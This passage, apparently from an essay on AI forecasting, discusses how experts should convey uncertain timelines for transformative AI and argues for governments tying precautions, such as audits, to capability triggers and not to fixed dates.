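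One answer is to be vaguer about dates. In an essay, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. One commenter objected that this means nothing to most of his own friends. Another thought that people in the field should warn about an early danger even if it is less than 50% likely. Vaguer dates and early warnings both carry some risk, but forecasters who see a 30% chance of transformative AI in 2027 shouldn't hide it to protect their reputations.

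Governments can reduce the problem by tying precautions to triggers instead of dates. For example, a rule could require an audit once AI can do several weeks of research unaided. If that doesn't happen until 2035, the rule takes effect then, and the government will have spent little in the meantime. Zvi similarly thinks any plan for AI is bad if it assumes that the crucial events can't happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they don't.
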